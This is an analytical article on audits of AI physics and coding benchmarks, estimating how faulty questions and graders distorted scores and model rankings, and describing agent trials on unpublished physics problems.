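Even with perfect labels and a fair sample, the model's share of the rejections would not be its error rate. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 sound questions wrong and the grader makes no mistakes. The model is then responsible for all 10 rejections. Now add 190 questions with reference answers so wrong that no model would match them. The model is now responsible for only 10 of 200 rejections, or 5%, although it still gets 10% of the sound questions wrong.

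In symbols, with $M$ model errors, $B$ benchmark errors and $G$ grader errors, the share of rejections due to the model is

$$\frac{M}{M+B+G}.$$

More defective questions or worse grading will lower the fraction of answers marked wrong that are physics errors, so a low value can reflect a good model, a bad test, or both. The model's error rate is its mistakes divided by all its attempts at sound questions, including the attempts it got right.

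The corrected scores of Ansari and colleagues make an estimate possible. The four benchmarks have 359 retained questions, and the model attempted each one four times, for a total of 1,436 attempts. Multiplying out the mean@4 scores gives the number that the judge rejected:

| Benchmark | Retained questions | Attempts | Rejected by the judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 116 | 464 | 99 | 21.3% |
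| PHYBench | 87 | 348 | 34 | 9.8% |
| UGPhysics | 82 | 328 | 26 | 7.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 296 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Total | 359 | 1,436 | 175 | 12.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol therefore failed about one attempt in eight overall, and about one in five on HLE-Physics. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5 failed 241 attempts (16.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no access to tools, failed 264 (18.4%).

Ansari and colleagues accept that HLE-Physics and PHYBench still expose some real model errors, but say the raw rejection rates overstate the model's part by roughly a factor of ten. In the audit run this is about right for HLE-Physics, where the grader rejected every attempt on 98 questions and the reviewers blamed the model for 8. The factor of ten depends on giving the model several chances before counting a failure. For single attempts, the judge rejected 53% with the original HLE-Physics materials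 and 21% on the retained questions, so the raw rate was only about two and a half times the corrected one.

The 12.2% is a rough estimate of how often the model gets the physics wrong, because a language-model judge marked the answers and no physicist reviewed all 175 rejections. In the audit run, the model had one attempt at each question, and reviewers found only one model error among the 156 PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics questions that the team later retained. In the corrected evaluation, the judge rejected 6.7% of attempts at these questions, which would be about ten rejections in a single pass. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of these rejections may not be the model's mistakes, or the student reviewers may have accepted some wrong answers.

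As a rough estimate, if the judge rejected correct answers as often as the HLE-Physics grader did in the audit run (4 in 108), it would have wrongly rejected about 49, and correcting for them would lower the failure rate from 12.2% to about 9%. Any wrong answers the judge accepted would push the rate back up. The retained questions also favor GPT-5.6-Sol somewhat, because the team could remove a faulty question only if the model had failed it in the audit run.

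Whether 9% or 12% counts as rare depends on the work. A student with those results would get an excellent mark in most physics courses. In a calculation with ten steps, each depending on the one before, a 10% chance of error at each step would leave only a 35% chance of getting through without a mistake. (Real calculations are more forgiving, since a solver can check intermediate results, and a single benchmark question may already involve many steps.)

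These rates are also for models that are no longer the newest. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes a result of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. The Yale count cannot show how often either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6-Sol makes mistakes.

Reviewers found a faulty question, a faulty reference answer or a grading mistake in 238 of the 250 cases where these four benchmarks rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers under the rules of the audit run. That number would have been at least 216 even if every recorded dispute over model error had been decided against the model. For this model, a rejection was therefore poor evidence of a physics mistake, except on the sound questions in HLE-Physics, where most of the few rejections were correct.

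## How far scores rose after correction, and why

After the review, Ansari and colleagues scored the models again on the retained questions, with a language-model judge marking every benchmark. GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose on all six:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | mean@4 before | mean@4 corrected | pass@4 before | pass@4 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 55.9% | 91.4% |
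| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 72.0% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% (mean@5) | 87.5% | Unknown | 94.4% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 34.0% | 95.4% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 24.0% | 95.9% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 85.0% | 93.9% |

The first CritPt score comes from Artificial Analysis. The Yale team produced all the others itself.

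The increases range from 9 points on UGPhysics to 82 on PRISM-Physics. Corrected mean@4 scores, which average accuracy over four attempts, are between 87% and 95% on five of the six benchmarks and 79% on HLE-Physics. HLE-Physics also has the widest gap between mean@4 and the share of questions solved at least once in four attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91% of the retained HLE-Physics questions at least once. Ansari and colleagues consider mean@4 the better guide to the model's reliability.

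The other two leading models also did well, scoring about five or six points below GPT-5.6-Sol on the retained questions from the four benchmarks where the students reviewed the rejected answers.

### Open models and changes of rank

The team also tested three open models, whose weights anyone can download, on the expert-written benchmarks. The table gives mean@4 before and after correction, except that the first CritPt score is again Artificial Analysis' mean@5:

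| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 72.8% | 31.8% → 51.1% | 24.3% → 38.8% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% → 87.2% | 61.5% → 84.2% | 45.0% → 60.7% | 27.5% → 54.6% |
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 23.4% → 66.7% | 15.4% → 40.3% | 5.4% → 28.2% |

Only the strongest models score close to the ceiling on the corrected benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B still fails most of HLE-Physics and CritPt, and its gap with GPT-5.6-Sol grew on both, from 23 points to 40 on HLE-Physics. Most of that increase comes from dropping 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions. Hardly any model could match the reference answers to those 86, so they added almost nothing to the difference between two models, and removing them multiplies the gap by about 202/116, or 1.74.

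Correction changed some models' rankings. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol disappeared, and GPT-5.6-Sol finished ahead by one accepted attempt, 314 to 313. Someone choosing a model for physics from the original PHYBench scores would have picked Gemini largely because the grader could parse its formulas.

On CMT-Benchmark, Kimi K3 had one more accepted attempt than GPT-5.6-Sol before the audit (123 against 122 out of 200) and six fewer afterwards (165 against 171 out of 196). With only 49 questions, either difference could easily be due to chance.

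The change on HLE-Physics is larger but harder to trust. Kimi K3 was level with GPT-5.6-Sol before the audit and six points behind afterwards. The team had dropped only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed five times in a row, so that model had few accepted attempts to lose. Its accepted attempts fell from 382 to 365, while Kimi K3's fell from 380 to 338. Some of the attempts Kimi K3 lost may have matched faulty reference answers by luck. But if the team had chosen the questions to review from Kimi K3's failures instead, Kimi K3 would probably have compared better.

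### Regrading and removal

A score can rise after an audit because a better grader accepts correct answers that the old one rejected, or because questions the model failed no longer count.

On PHYBench, scores rose mainly because the new judge accepted more answers. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 26.5 accepted answers on 100 questions with the original grader, and 78.5 on 87 questions with the new judge. On HLE-Physics, which already had a language-model judge, the average number of accepted answers fell slightly, from 95.5 to 91.2, but the score rose because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116.

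The two causes of the rise can be separated by counting the dropped questions as failures instead of removing them. The difference between the resulting score and the original is the effect of the new marking, and the rest of the rise comes from removing questions.

| Benchmark | Original score | New marking, dropped questions count as failures | Corrected score | Change from marking | Change from removal |
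|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 78.5% | 90.2% | +52.0 | +11.7 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 70.0% | 94.6% | +57.0 | +24.6 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 75.5% | 92.1% | −7.5 | +16.6 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 45.2% | 78.7% | −2.1 | +33.5 |

The two negative numbers come from the calculation, not from a stricter new judge. The original graders had accepted some answers to questions that the team later dropped, and the calculation counts those answers as failures. It therefore gives a cautious estimate of the new marking's effect. Even so, the new marking explains most of the rise on the two benchmarks that had relied on fixed rules, and removing questions explains all of it on the other two.

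There is little sign that the new judge inflated the PHYBench score by accepting wrong answers. In the audit run, the old grader accepted answers to 44 questions and the physicist reviewers accepted answers to 40 more, so 84 of the 87 retained questions had a right answer within five attempts. In the new scoring, which used a different set of answers, the judge accepted at least one of four answers on 83 of the 87 questions.

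### The objection to one-sided removal

Removing only questions that a model failed raises its score, even if nothing is wrong with those questions. Suppose a grader accepts 50 of a model's 100 answers, and a reviewer then removes 25 of the 50 failed questions at random. The score rises from 50% to 67% (50 of 75).

This objection matters most for HLE-Physics. The team dropped 86 of the 98 questions in the rejected pile and none of the 104 others. If it had picked those 86 at random from the pile, the corrected score would have been about the same. The rise to 78.7% is therefore not separate evidence that the questions were faulty. That evidence comes from the reviewers' labels and the published examples, such as the impossible answer to the problem about the four stars.

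How much the one-sidedness inflates the score depends on how many of the 104 accepted questions are also faulty. If GPT-5.6-Sol failed every attempt at the 12 sound questions from the rejected pile, it must have succeeded on about 88% of its attempts at the other 104. In that case, if a third of those 104 were faulty and the model did as well on them as on the rest, dropping them too would lower the corrected score to about 75%. If 60% were faulty, the share that reviewers found in CMT-Benchmark, the score would be about 68%, still far above 47.3%.

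Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after correction cover different questions, but say the model often solved a question correctly despite a wrong reference answer, so the dropped questions are not simply the ones it could not do. Results from the other two expert-written benchmarks allow a rough test of this argument. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on at least 78% of its attempts at the repaired questions in CMT-Benchmark and at least 64% in CritPt. If the team had repaired all 86 HLE-Physics questions and the model had done equally well on them, its score on the full 202 would have been between 72% and 78%. If it had answered only half of the repaired questions correctly, its score would have been 66%. The score would have stayed near its original level only if the model had failed almost all of them.

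### The rise on CMT-Benchmark

CMT-Benchmark is the best evidence against the objection because specialists examined all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered. They repaired 29 and dropped only one. Dropping that question can account for at most 1.2 points of the rise from 61.0% to 87.2%. The team used the same judge before and after, so a change of judge cannot explain the rest. Apart from some chance variation between runs, nearly all of the 26 points must come from the repairs to the questions and reference answers.

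Some of the repaired questions are probably easier than intended. Adding a missing boundary condition or dimension makes a question answerable, but may also reveal part of the solution. Qwen3.8-27B's result may be a sign of this. It is the weakest of the four models in the table, yet it gained the most, 27 points, as its accepted attempts rose from 55 to 107. If the main fault had been wrong reference answers to very hard problems, correcting them should have helped a weak model less than a strong one.

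The reviewers were also allowed to use AI tools, and one who relied on a GPT model might have written a reference answer that favored GPT-5.6-Sol. The scores show little sign of this, since Kimi K3 gained 23 points and Qwen3.8-27B gained slightly more than GPT-5.6-Sol. Ansari and colleagues caution that the repairs involved expert judgment and that the scores before and after correction may not be strictly comparable.

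### CritPt: 32.3%, 82.6% and 87.5%

CritPt has the most striking rise among the expert-written benchmarks and the least certain explanation. GPT-5.6-Sol has three average scores on it:

| Questions | Marking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 70, original wording | Official grading server | 32.3% |
| The 56 reviewed, original wording | Yale team | 82.6% |
| The 54 retained, 19 of them repaired | Yale team | 87.5% |

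The press compared scores of 32% and 94.4%, but 7 points of that 62-point difference come only from the switch to pass@4. The mix-up is understandable, because the summary on the preprint's web page also gives 94.4%, though it labels the figure as pass@4. The abstract in the revised paper of 20 October leads with 87.5%. PRISM-Physics shows a larger rise with the same measure on both sides, from 13.0% to 94.6%. The News International also wrote that scores rose after the flawed questions "were fixed", but the team dropped those questions on four of the six benchmarks.

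The middle row of the table shows that the repairs had little to do with the rise on CritPt. The Yale team accepted 185 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 224 attempts with the original wording and 189 of 216 after the repairs. About 50 of the 55 points are therefore the difference between the official server's evaluation and the Yale team's evaluation of questions with the same wording.

The 14 questions that the team didn't review cannot explain the rise. The official server accepted 113 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 350 attempts. Even if the model had failed every attempt at those 14 questions, its official score on the other 56 would have been 113 out of 280, or 40.4%, which is still 42 points below its corrected score.

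The official answers may be wrong or may rest on conventions that the questions don't state. In the Kitaev challenge, for example, the model and the reviewer could both have used Pauli matrices while the author used spin operators, and the server would have rejected an energy that the Yale team accepted. The reviewers found faults in 21 of the 56 questions, so hidden conventions in these could account for at most 37.5 points. That maximum would cover almost the whole gap if the model had also failed all 14 unreviewed questions, but both assumptions are extreme. Some official answers to clearly worded questions could also be wrong, and the Yale team could not have noticed because the answers are not public.

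Another possibility is that the server rejects right answers because of their form. When Artificial Analysis tested models on the original CritPt, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model first solved the challenge, then converted its response into a code template for the server to check. A model could solve the physics and still lose the mark in the second step, for example by returning two results in the wrong order. A reviewer or a language-model judge would probably overlook that mistake.

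The test conditions also differed. Artificial Analysis ran the original CritPt without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. The Yale team ran GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with tools enabled. Many CritPt challenges need a numerical result, and a model that can run a program is less likely to make a mistake in a long calculation. Some of the 50-point gain may therefore come from better performance rather than changes in marking.

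Finally, the Yale team's own answers may be wrong. If the one specialist assigned to a question relied on an AI model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-5.6-Sol, the specialist and GPT-5.6-Sol would agree on a wrong answer. This could plausibly explain a few points of the increase, but explaining 42 or more would require it to happen on nearly half of the questions. The judge also rejected 155 of Qwen3.8-27B's 216 attempts on the same retained questions, which is evidence against very lenient marking. Kimi K3's score rose by a factor of 2.8 and GPT-5.6-Sol's by 2.7, so the reviewers' answers do not seem to have favored GPT-5.6-Sol in particular, though they could still contain mistakes that several models share.

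A test on the official server could settle much of this, although the server returns only a total score. Artificial Analysis grants researchers access case by case. If the Yale team submitted the answers that its judge had accepted on the original wording, a high score would mean that tools made most of the difference, while a low score would suggest that the answers or the marking did. CritPt's makers could then compare their official answers with the reviewers' answers, and a new specialist who had seen neither could solve the questions on which they differ. Rejections where the two reference answers agree would be failures of the server or of the code conversion.

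### Newer models and CritPt v2

Newer models have barely improved on the original CritPt. At the end of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* leaderboard with 35.7%, only about three points above GPT-5.6-Sol. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 88.4% on a version of CritPt that Anthropic's experts corrected separately.

A plateau near one-third could mean that the official evaluation rejects right answers to most of the questions, or that the remaining questions are too hard without tools. The Fable 5.1 score doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic changed the questions and used its own judge.

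CritPt's makers have since revised the benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis, they and other physicists reviewed the 70 challenges to correct underspecified statements, errors and typos. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis also adopted the makers' improvements to the grading and regraded every model on the new version, CritPt v2. Like the Yale team, the makers thus found faults in both the questions and the marking.

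The corrections seem to have had a large effect on scores. When CritPt v2 came out, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 challenges in all five attempts. Each therefore scored at least 30 out of 70, or 43%, which is higher than any model's score on the original. This result comes from the official server, so it doesn't depend on the Yale reviewers or their judge. But the test conditions also changed. Models can now run Python in a sandbox, with up to 50 turns and no internet access, and they enter their answers directly in the code template. The rise from about a third to at least 43% could come from the corrected questions, the tools or the simpler way of submitting answers. Running the original questions under the new conditions would separate the effect of the corrections from that of the other two changes.

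Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 solved challenges out of its main index and reports accuracy on the other 40, which it calls the hard subset. Removing solved challenges automatically lowers scores, just as dropping failed questions raises them. A model that gets 56 of the 70 challenges right, including all 30 solved ones, scores 80% on the full set but 65% (26 of 40) on the hard subset.

Selecting the hard subset also concentrates any faults that the revision missed, because seven models are unlikely to match a wrong reference answer in every attempt. If five faulty challenges remained and all of them ended up in the hard subset, they would make up 7% of CritPt v2 but 12.5% of the subset.

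## Other audits of AI tests, and replies from test makers

Anthropic's experts corrected 31 CritPt problem statements that had missing information, ambiguities or typos. Anthropic counts 71 CritPt problems in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a report on the models' abilities and risks), so the experts found faults in 44% of the benchmark. The Yale team found faults in 38% of the questions it reviewed.

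The two groups may have objected to different questions despite their similar rates, and neither document compares the two lists. If both had picked questions at random, about nine of the Yale team's 21 faulty questions would also be among Anthropic's 31. An overlap well above nine would be good evidence that both found real defects. Fable 5.1's 88.4% on the corrected version, which Ansari and colleagues give as a mean@16, is also hard to interpret because the system card has no score on the original wording under the same conditions.

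### Humanity's Last Exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen group develops language models. Outside experts judged each question, reference answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then decided which questions to accept unchanged, and accepted 668. When a question seemed repairable, two expert teams separately proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions, and the team labeled the other 689 "uncertain".

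The audit revised 1,143 questions, or 46%, but not all of them had caused models to be marked unfairly, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which the grader never uses. Score changes give a better estimate of the share that did. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the text-only questions whose problem or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table. The uncertain questions, 28% of the exam, may contain more faults.

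The same calculation gives each model's approximate score on the questions whose problem and answer stayed the same:

| Model | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | About 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | About 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | About 24% |

The repaired questions were easier than the rest, especially for the weakest model. One likely reason is that Humanity's Last Exam admitted only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so an easy question could get in if its reference answer was wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes the same effect in image recognition, where selecting images that models fail also selects images with wrong labels. The repairs may also have given hints, and models had suggested some of the repairs.

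This pattern weakens the objection that the Yale team raised scores by dropping questions the model could not answer. If the 86 questions dropped from HLE-Physics resemble those Zhai and colleagues repaired, GPT-5.6-Sol would probably have done about as well on them as on the rest.

*HLE-Verified* is less decisive on physics. Among the physics questions that did not pass unchanged, its reviewers judged only 30% of the problem statements valid, but they labeled most of the others uncertain rather than wrong. The Yale reviewers had to choose one of three labels, none of which was "uncertain", so some of their 86 benchmark errors might have been labeled uncertain under the Alibaba rules.

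One physics repair is easy to check. It concerns an exciton, an electron bound to the positively charged gap it leaves behind in a solid. The original solution confused three energies and arrived at a negative value for the Rydberg energy, which sets the scale of the binding and has to be positive. The repaired solution has a Rydberg energy of 0.5 eV, with binding energies of 2 eV in the first state and 0.08 eV in the third. These fit the standard formula for an exciton confined to two dimensions:

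$$E_n = \frac{0.5\ \text{eV}}{(n-\frac12)^2}, \qquad E_1 = 2\ \text{eV}, \qquad E_3 = 0.08\ \text{eV}.$$

Zhai and colleagues also compared the models' stated confidence with their results. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between the two, fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. The model had often been confident in answers that the original exam marked wrong, so such answers are a good place to start looking for faulty questions.

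In July 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organization, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an audit that Ansari and colleagues cite. Zhai and colleagues later reported compatible figures. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, they found 38% of the reference answers invalid.

### SciCode

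The closest parallel to the Yale audit is a review of SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark that breaks research problems, many from physics, into steps. A model writes code for each step, and numerical tests compare the output with reference values. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 65 test problems, regardless of how models had done on them. A reviewer rederived each problem's results, and every reported defect then went through a second pass meant to refute it.

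The team found 263 defects. It dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the other 64. Of the 262 defects in those 64 problems, 192 could make the tests reject a correct solution. Unstated conventions were the largest group, with 77 cases. In one, the model had to write a matrix as a product of two others, $Q$ and $R$. Flipping the sign of the last column of $Q$ and the last row of $R$ leaves the product unchanged, just as $5 = 1\times5 = (-1)\times(-5)$. The problem did not specify which sign to use, but the test accepted only one. The Kitaev challenge in CritPt has the same kind of fault.

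A problem counts as solved only if every step passes, so one defective step can spoil a whole problem. The 192 defects affect 155 of the 287 steps (54%) and 58 of the 64 problems (91%). After the repairs, with the test software unchanged, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 58.2% to 98.3% of steps and from 23.4% to 92.2% of whole problems. All twelve models gained at least 53 percentage points on whole problems. The objection to one-sided removal does not apply here, because the team repaired the questions instead of removing those that a model had failed.

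The team also looked for mistakes in the models' favor, which the Yale review could not find because it covered only rejected answers. It found only eight tests that were too lenient, compared with the 192 defects that worked against correct solutions. If physics benchmarks are similar, the 252 accepted answers that no Yale reviewer read probably include few wrong ones. They may not be similar, though, because a numerical test and a language-model judge can fail in different ways.

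The models still had weaknesses. GPT-5.5 solved 91% of the corrected SciCode problems when given the background notes that experts wrote for each step, but only 66% without them. One problem specified an unusual form of an equation, and without the notes, all three models the team examined used the textbook form. GPT-5.6-Sol made similar mistakes in the Yale evaluation when it answered a related question instead of the one asked, or used a result that did not apply.

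### SWE-bench

Software engineering benchmarks have gone through two rounds of audits. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix bugs that programmers have already fixed in public code, and hidden tests check its fixes. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each task, and in 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Those 500 tasks also had many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a programmer who fixes the bug and names the function something else fails.

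The company also found that some of the tasks had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the description did not clearly ask for. Contamination can therefore mask a faulty question by helping a model pass it.

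OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it later audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own views before seeing the AI analysis, and their review put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

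The engineers found more faults than the AI-led review did, which is relevant to the worry that AI-written preliminary reviews led the Yale students to see faults that were not there. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports a stronger result for one set of images, in which AI judges missed almost all the labeling errors that a human annotator found. These results show that AI reviewers do not always exaggerate faults, but neither rules out that they do so in physics.

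These audits chose their questions in different ways, so the fairest comparison is the faulty share of each whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | Auditor | Questions examined | Faulty share of the whole | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | Anthropic | Not specified | 44% | No original score for comparison |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | All | About 26%, plus 28% uncertain | +8 to +12 points |
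| SciCode | Hu and colleagues | All | 54% of steps | +53 to +70 points on whole problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 often failed | At least 16% | Not rescored |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 flagged by a filter | 27% to 34% | Not rescored |

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified applies only to the tasks that were audited, which were ones o3 often failed. As a share of the whole benchmark, it is 16%. Similarly, the Yale figure of 95.2% for benchmark and grader errors is a share of rejected answers, not of all answers.

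Models can pass broken tasks. The best model on SWE-bench Pro had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 75 of the roughly 219 broken ones. The engineers judged that 9.4% of all the tasks had tests that check too little, which would let incomplete fixes pass.

Anthropic, Alibaba and OpenAI also had an interest in the results of their audits, because their models look better when a test turns out to be unfair. Anthropic's system card lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 81.2% for Fable 5.1 and 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, so OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the test. But OpenAI had earlier discredited SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create.

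### How test makers have responded

CritPt's makers responded with CritPt v2, which fixes underspecified statements, errors and typos. Anthropic and the Yale team reported the same kinds of fault. Zhu and colleagues last revised the makers' paper on 8 May 2026, four months before the Yale audit appeared, so it is not a reply to that audit.

The correction matters beyond physics because Artificial Analysis gave CritPt a weight of 10% in version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. If GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 87.5% on CritPt instead of 32.3%, its index score would have been about 5.5 points higher. Artificial Analysis says version 5.0.1 of the index uses CritPt v2 and a version of Humanity's Last Exam called HLE-Diamond.

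Some test makers accept corrections quickly. When Anthropic ran BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it found that a typo in the instructions had swapped all four camera positions in the pictures shown to the model. The grader also rejected some correct shapes because of how the model had stored them. Anthropic reports that the official version now includes its fixes for both problems.

PHYBench's makers, by contrast, did not supply the 400 unpublished answers that the Yale team asked for. They may have had a good reason, because published solutions can end up in training data. OpenAI found this with SWE-bench Verified and now recommends measures such as password protection. But outsiders can't check answers that are kept secret. Giving independent reviewers confidential access would protect the test while letting people other than its makers find mistakes.

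Outside teams have released corrected versions of some tests, such as HLE-Verified and SciCode-Verified, which now exist alongside the originals, so a reported score means little unless the version is given. Faults in a test can also affect other research that uses it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used SciCode's tests to decide which programs were defective, then warned that some of the programs it had labeled defective might be correct.

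### Can a faulty test still rank models?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and the article says he has studied why they drive progress despite their faults. The article's main example of their influence is ImageNet, an image classification test. In 2012 a neural network beat the other methods on it by a wide margin, and that win set off the growth of deep learning. The network's ranking mattered rather than its exact score.

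A test can get the order right even when all its scores are too low. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the questions is faulty. Let $p_i$ be model $i$'s accuracy on the sound questions, and $m_i$ the rate at which the grader accepts its answers to the faulty ones. The difference between two models' scores is then

$$S_1 - S_2 = (1-\rho)(p_1-p_2) + \rho(m_1-m_2).$$

If both models score the same on the faulty questions, the gap between them shrinks but their order doesn't change. If the weaker model does better on the faulty questions, it can overtake the stronger one. With 10% of questions faulty, it would need a 45-point advantage on them to cancel a 5-point deficit on the sound questions. With half the questions faulty, a 5-point advantage would be enough.

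On the full Humanity's Last Exam, 20 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models kept their order after the revision. The other pair was tied before it. The original scores ranged from 20% to 40%, and only about a quarter of the questions changed in a way that affected marking.

SciCode's ranking held up much worse. Leaving out ties, 22 of 60 pairs of models changed order on whole-problem scores after correction. Among the ten models with the best corrected scores, 22 of 39 pairs did, so the original order predicted the corrected one no better than chance. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth. It had originally solved 17 of the 64 problems, but only six of the 64 were free of defects that could reject a correct solution, so at least 11 of the problems it solved were faulty. Hu and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, since most of these scores come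 from a single run, and the top ten had originally solved only 11 to 17 problems each.

Ranking errors are an old concern. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller on how wrong labels affect the choice of model. It also cites MMLU-Redux, a manual review of errors in a widely used knowledge test, and an audit of database queries in which corrections changed the ranking of methods.

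Grading faults can distort rankings because they can favor some models' styles over others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a fixed grader that marked six companies' models on questions about business documents. On one question, it accepted 12 of 36 answers, all from three companies' models, which had included a detail that the question did not ask for. An automated second grader was more flexible but sometimes too lenient, and human reviewers rejected 4 of the 34 answers that it had newly accepted. PHYBench's original grader similarly favored Gemini 3.1 Pro's way of writing formulas.

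## Solving set problems compared with doing physics research

Whoever writes a benchmark question has already done much of the physics by choosing a system, deciding what to leave out and, usually, making sure that an answer exists. A physicist doing research has to make those choices without knowing whether they will lead to an answer.

Work on black holes shows how much can come before the calculation. Physicists want to know whether information that falls into a black hole ever comes out again. They turned this into a sharper question: when does the entropy of the escaping radiation stop rising? They call that moment the Page time, $t_P$. A real black hole is too hard to treat exactly, so they looked for simplified universes in which the entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest of several surfaces. In some of these, one candidate surface has an area $A_1(t)$ that grows with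 time, and another has a constant area $A_2$. The entropy stops rising when

$$A_1(t_P) = A_2.$$

Finding $t_P$ for a given universe is a set problem whose numerical answer a grader can check, but the earlier steps had no reference answer.

Sous, for all his confidence about well-defined problems, says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can run research from end to end.

### The Yale team's trial on open problems

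Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of the kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents fully solved none of the problems and made considerably less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics.

The preprint's conclusion covers this trial in two sentences and doesn't name the problems. Failing to solve "several" open problems is weak evidence by itself, since experts had failed to solve them too. The comparison with mathematics is more informative, though it depends on whether the physics problems were about as hard as the mathematical ones.

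Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a write-up of an autonomous agent for theoretical physics, suggests one reason for the gap. A coding agent can run its code, and a mathematics agent can submit its proof to a checker such as Lean. An agent working on theoretical physics has no experiment to check against at first, and its arguments are rarely formal enough for a proof checker. It can therefore make a bad approximation and still reach a reasonable-looking number.

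### Fifty unpublished problems

The collection of 50 problems grew out of one unpublished problem that Suvrat Raju had tried on a model. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for problems close to current research, with answers that are easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed something in one of their recent papers and redid the calculation.

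The Page time problem is of the second kind. Raju and others had published the calculation for a universe with five dimensions, and the solver has to repeat it for four. That means finding the paper, adapting its equations and solving them numerically. The equations break down at the end points, so the solver starts slightly inside them with an approximate series. The usual method, called shooting, is to guess a starting value, follow the solution across, see how far it misses the condition at the other side, and adjust the guess. The whole problem took Raju about a day, even though he had helped write the original paper.

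The team asked for numerical answers, which avoided the need to compare formulas by fixed rules or have a language model judge them. One problem concerns the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The contributor had asked for a formula, but the team specified a solid that absorbs energy in portions of 16.6 eV and asked for the rates at axion masses of 25 eV and 15 eV. A slow axion has hardly any energy beyond its mass, so the lighter one cannot supply a full portion and its rate should be zero. A solver who misses that threshold will get a wrong number even if their formula is correct.

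Five agents attempted each problem once with web search and once without:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
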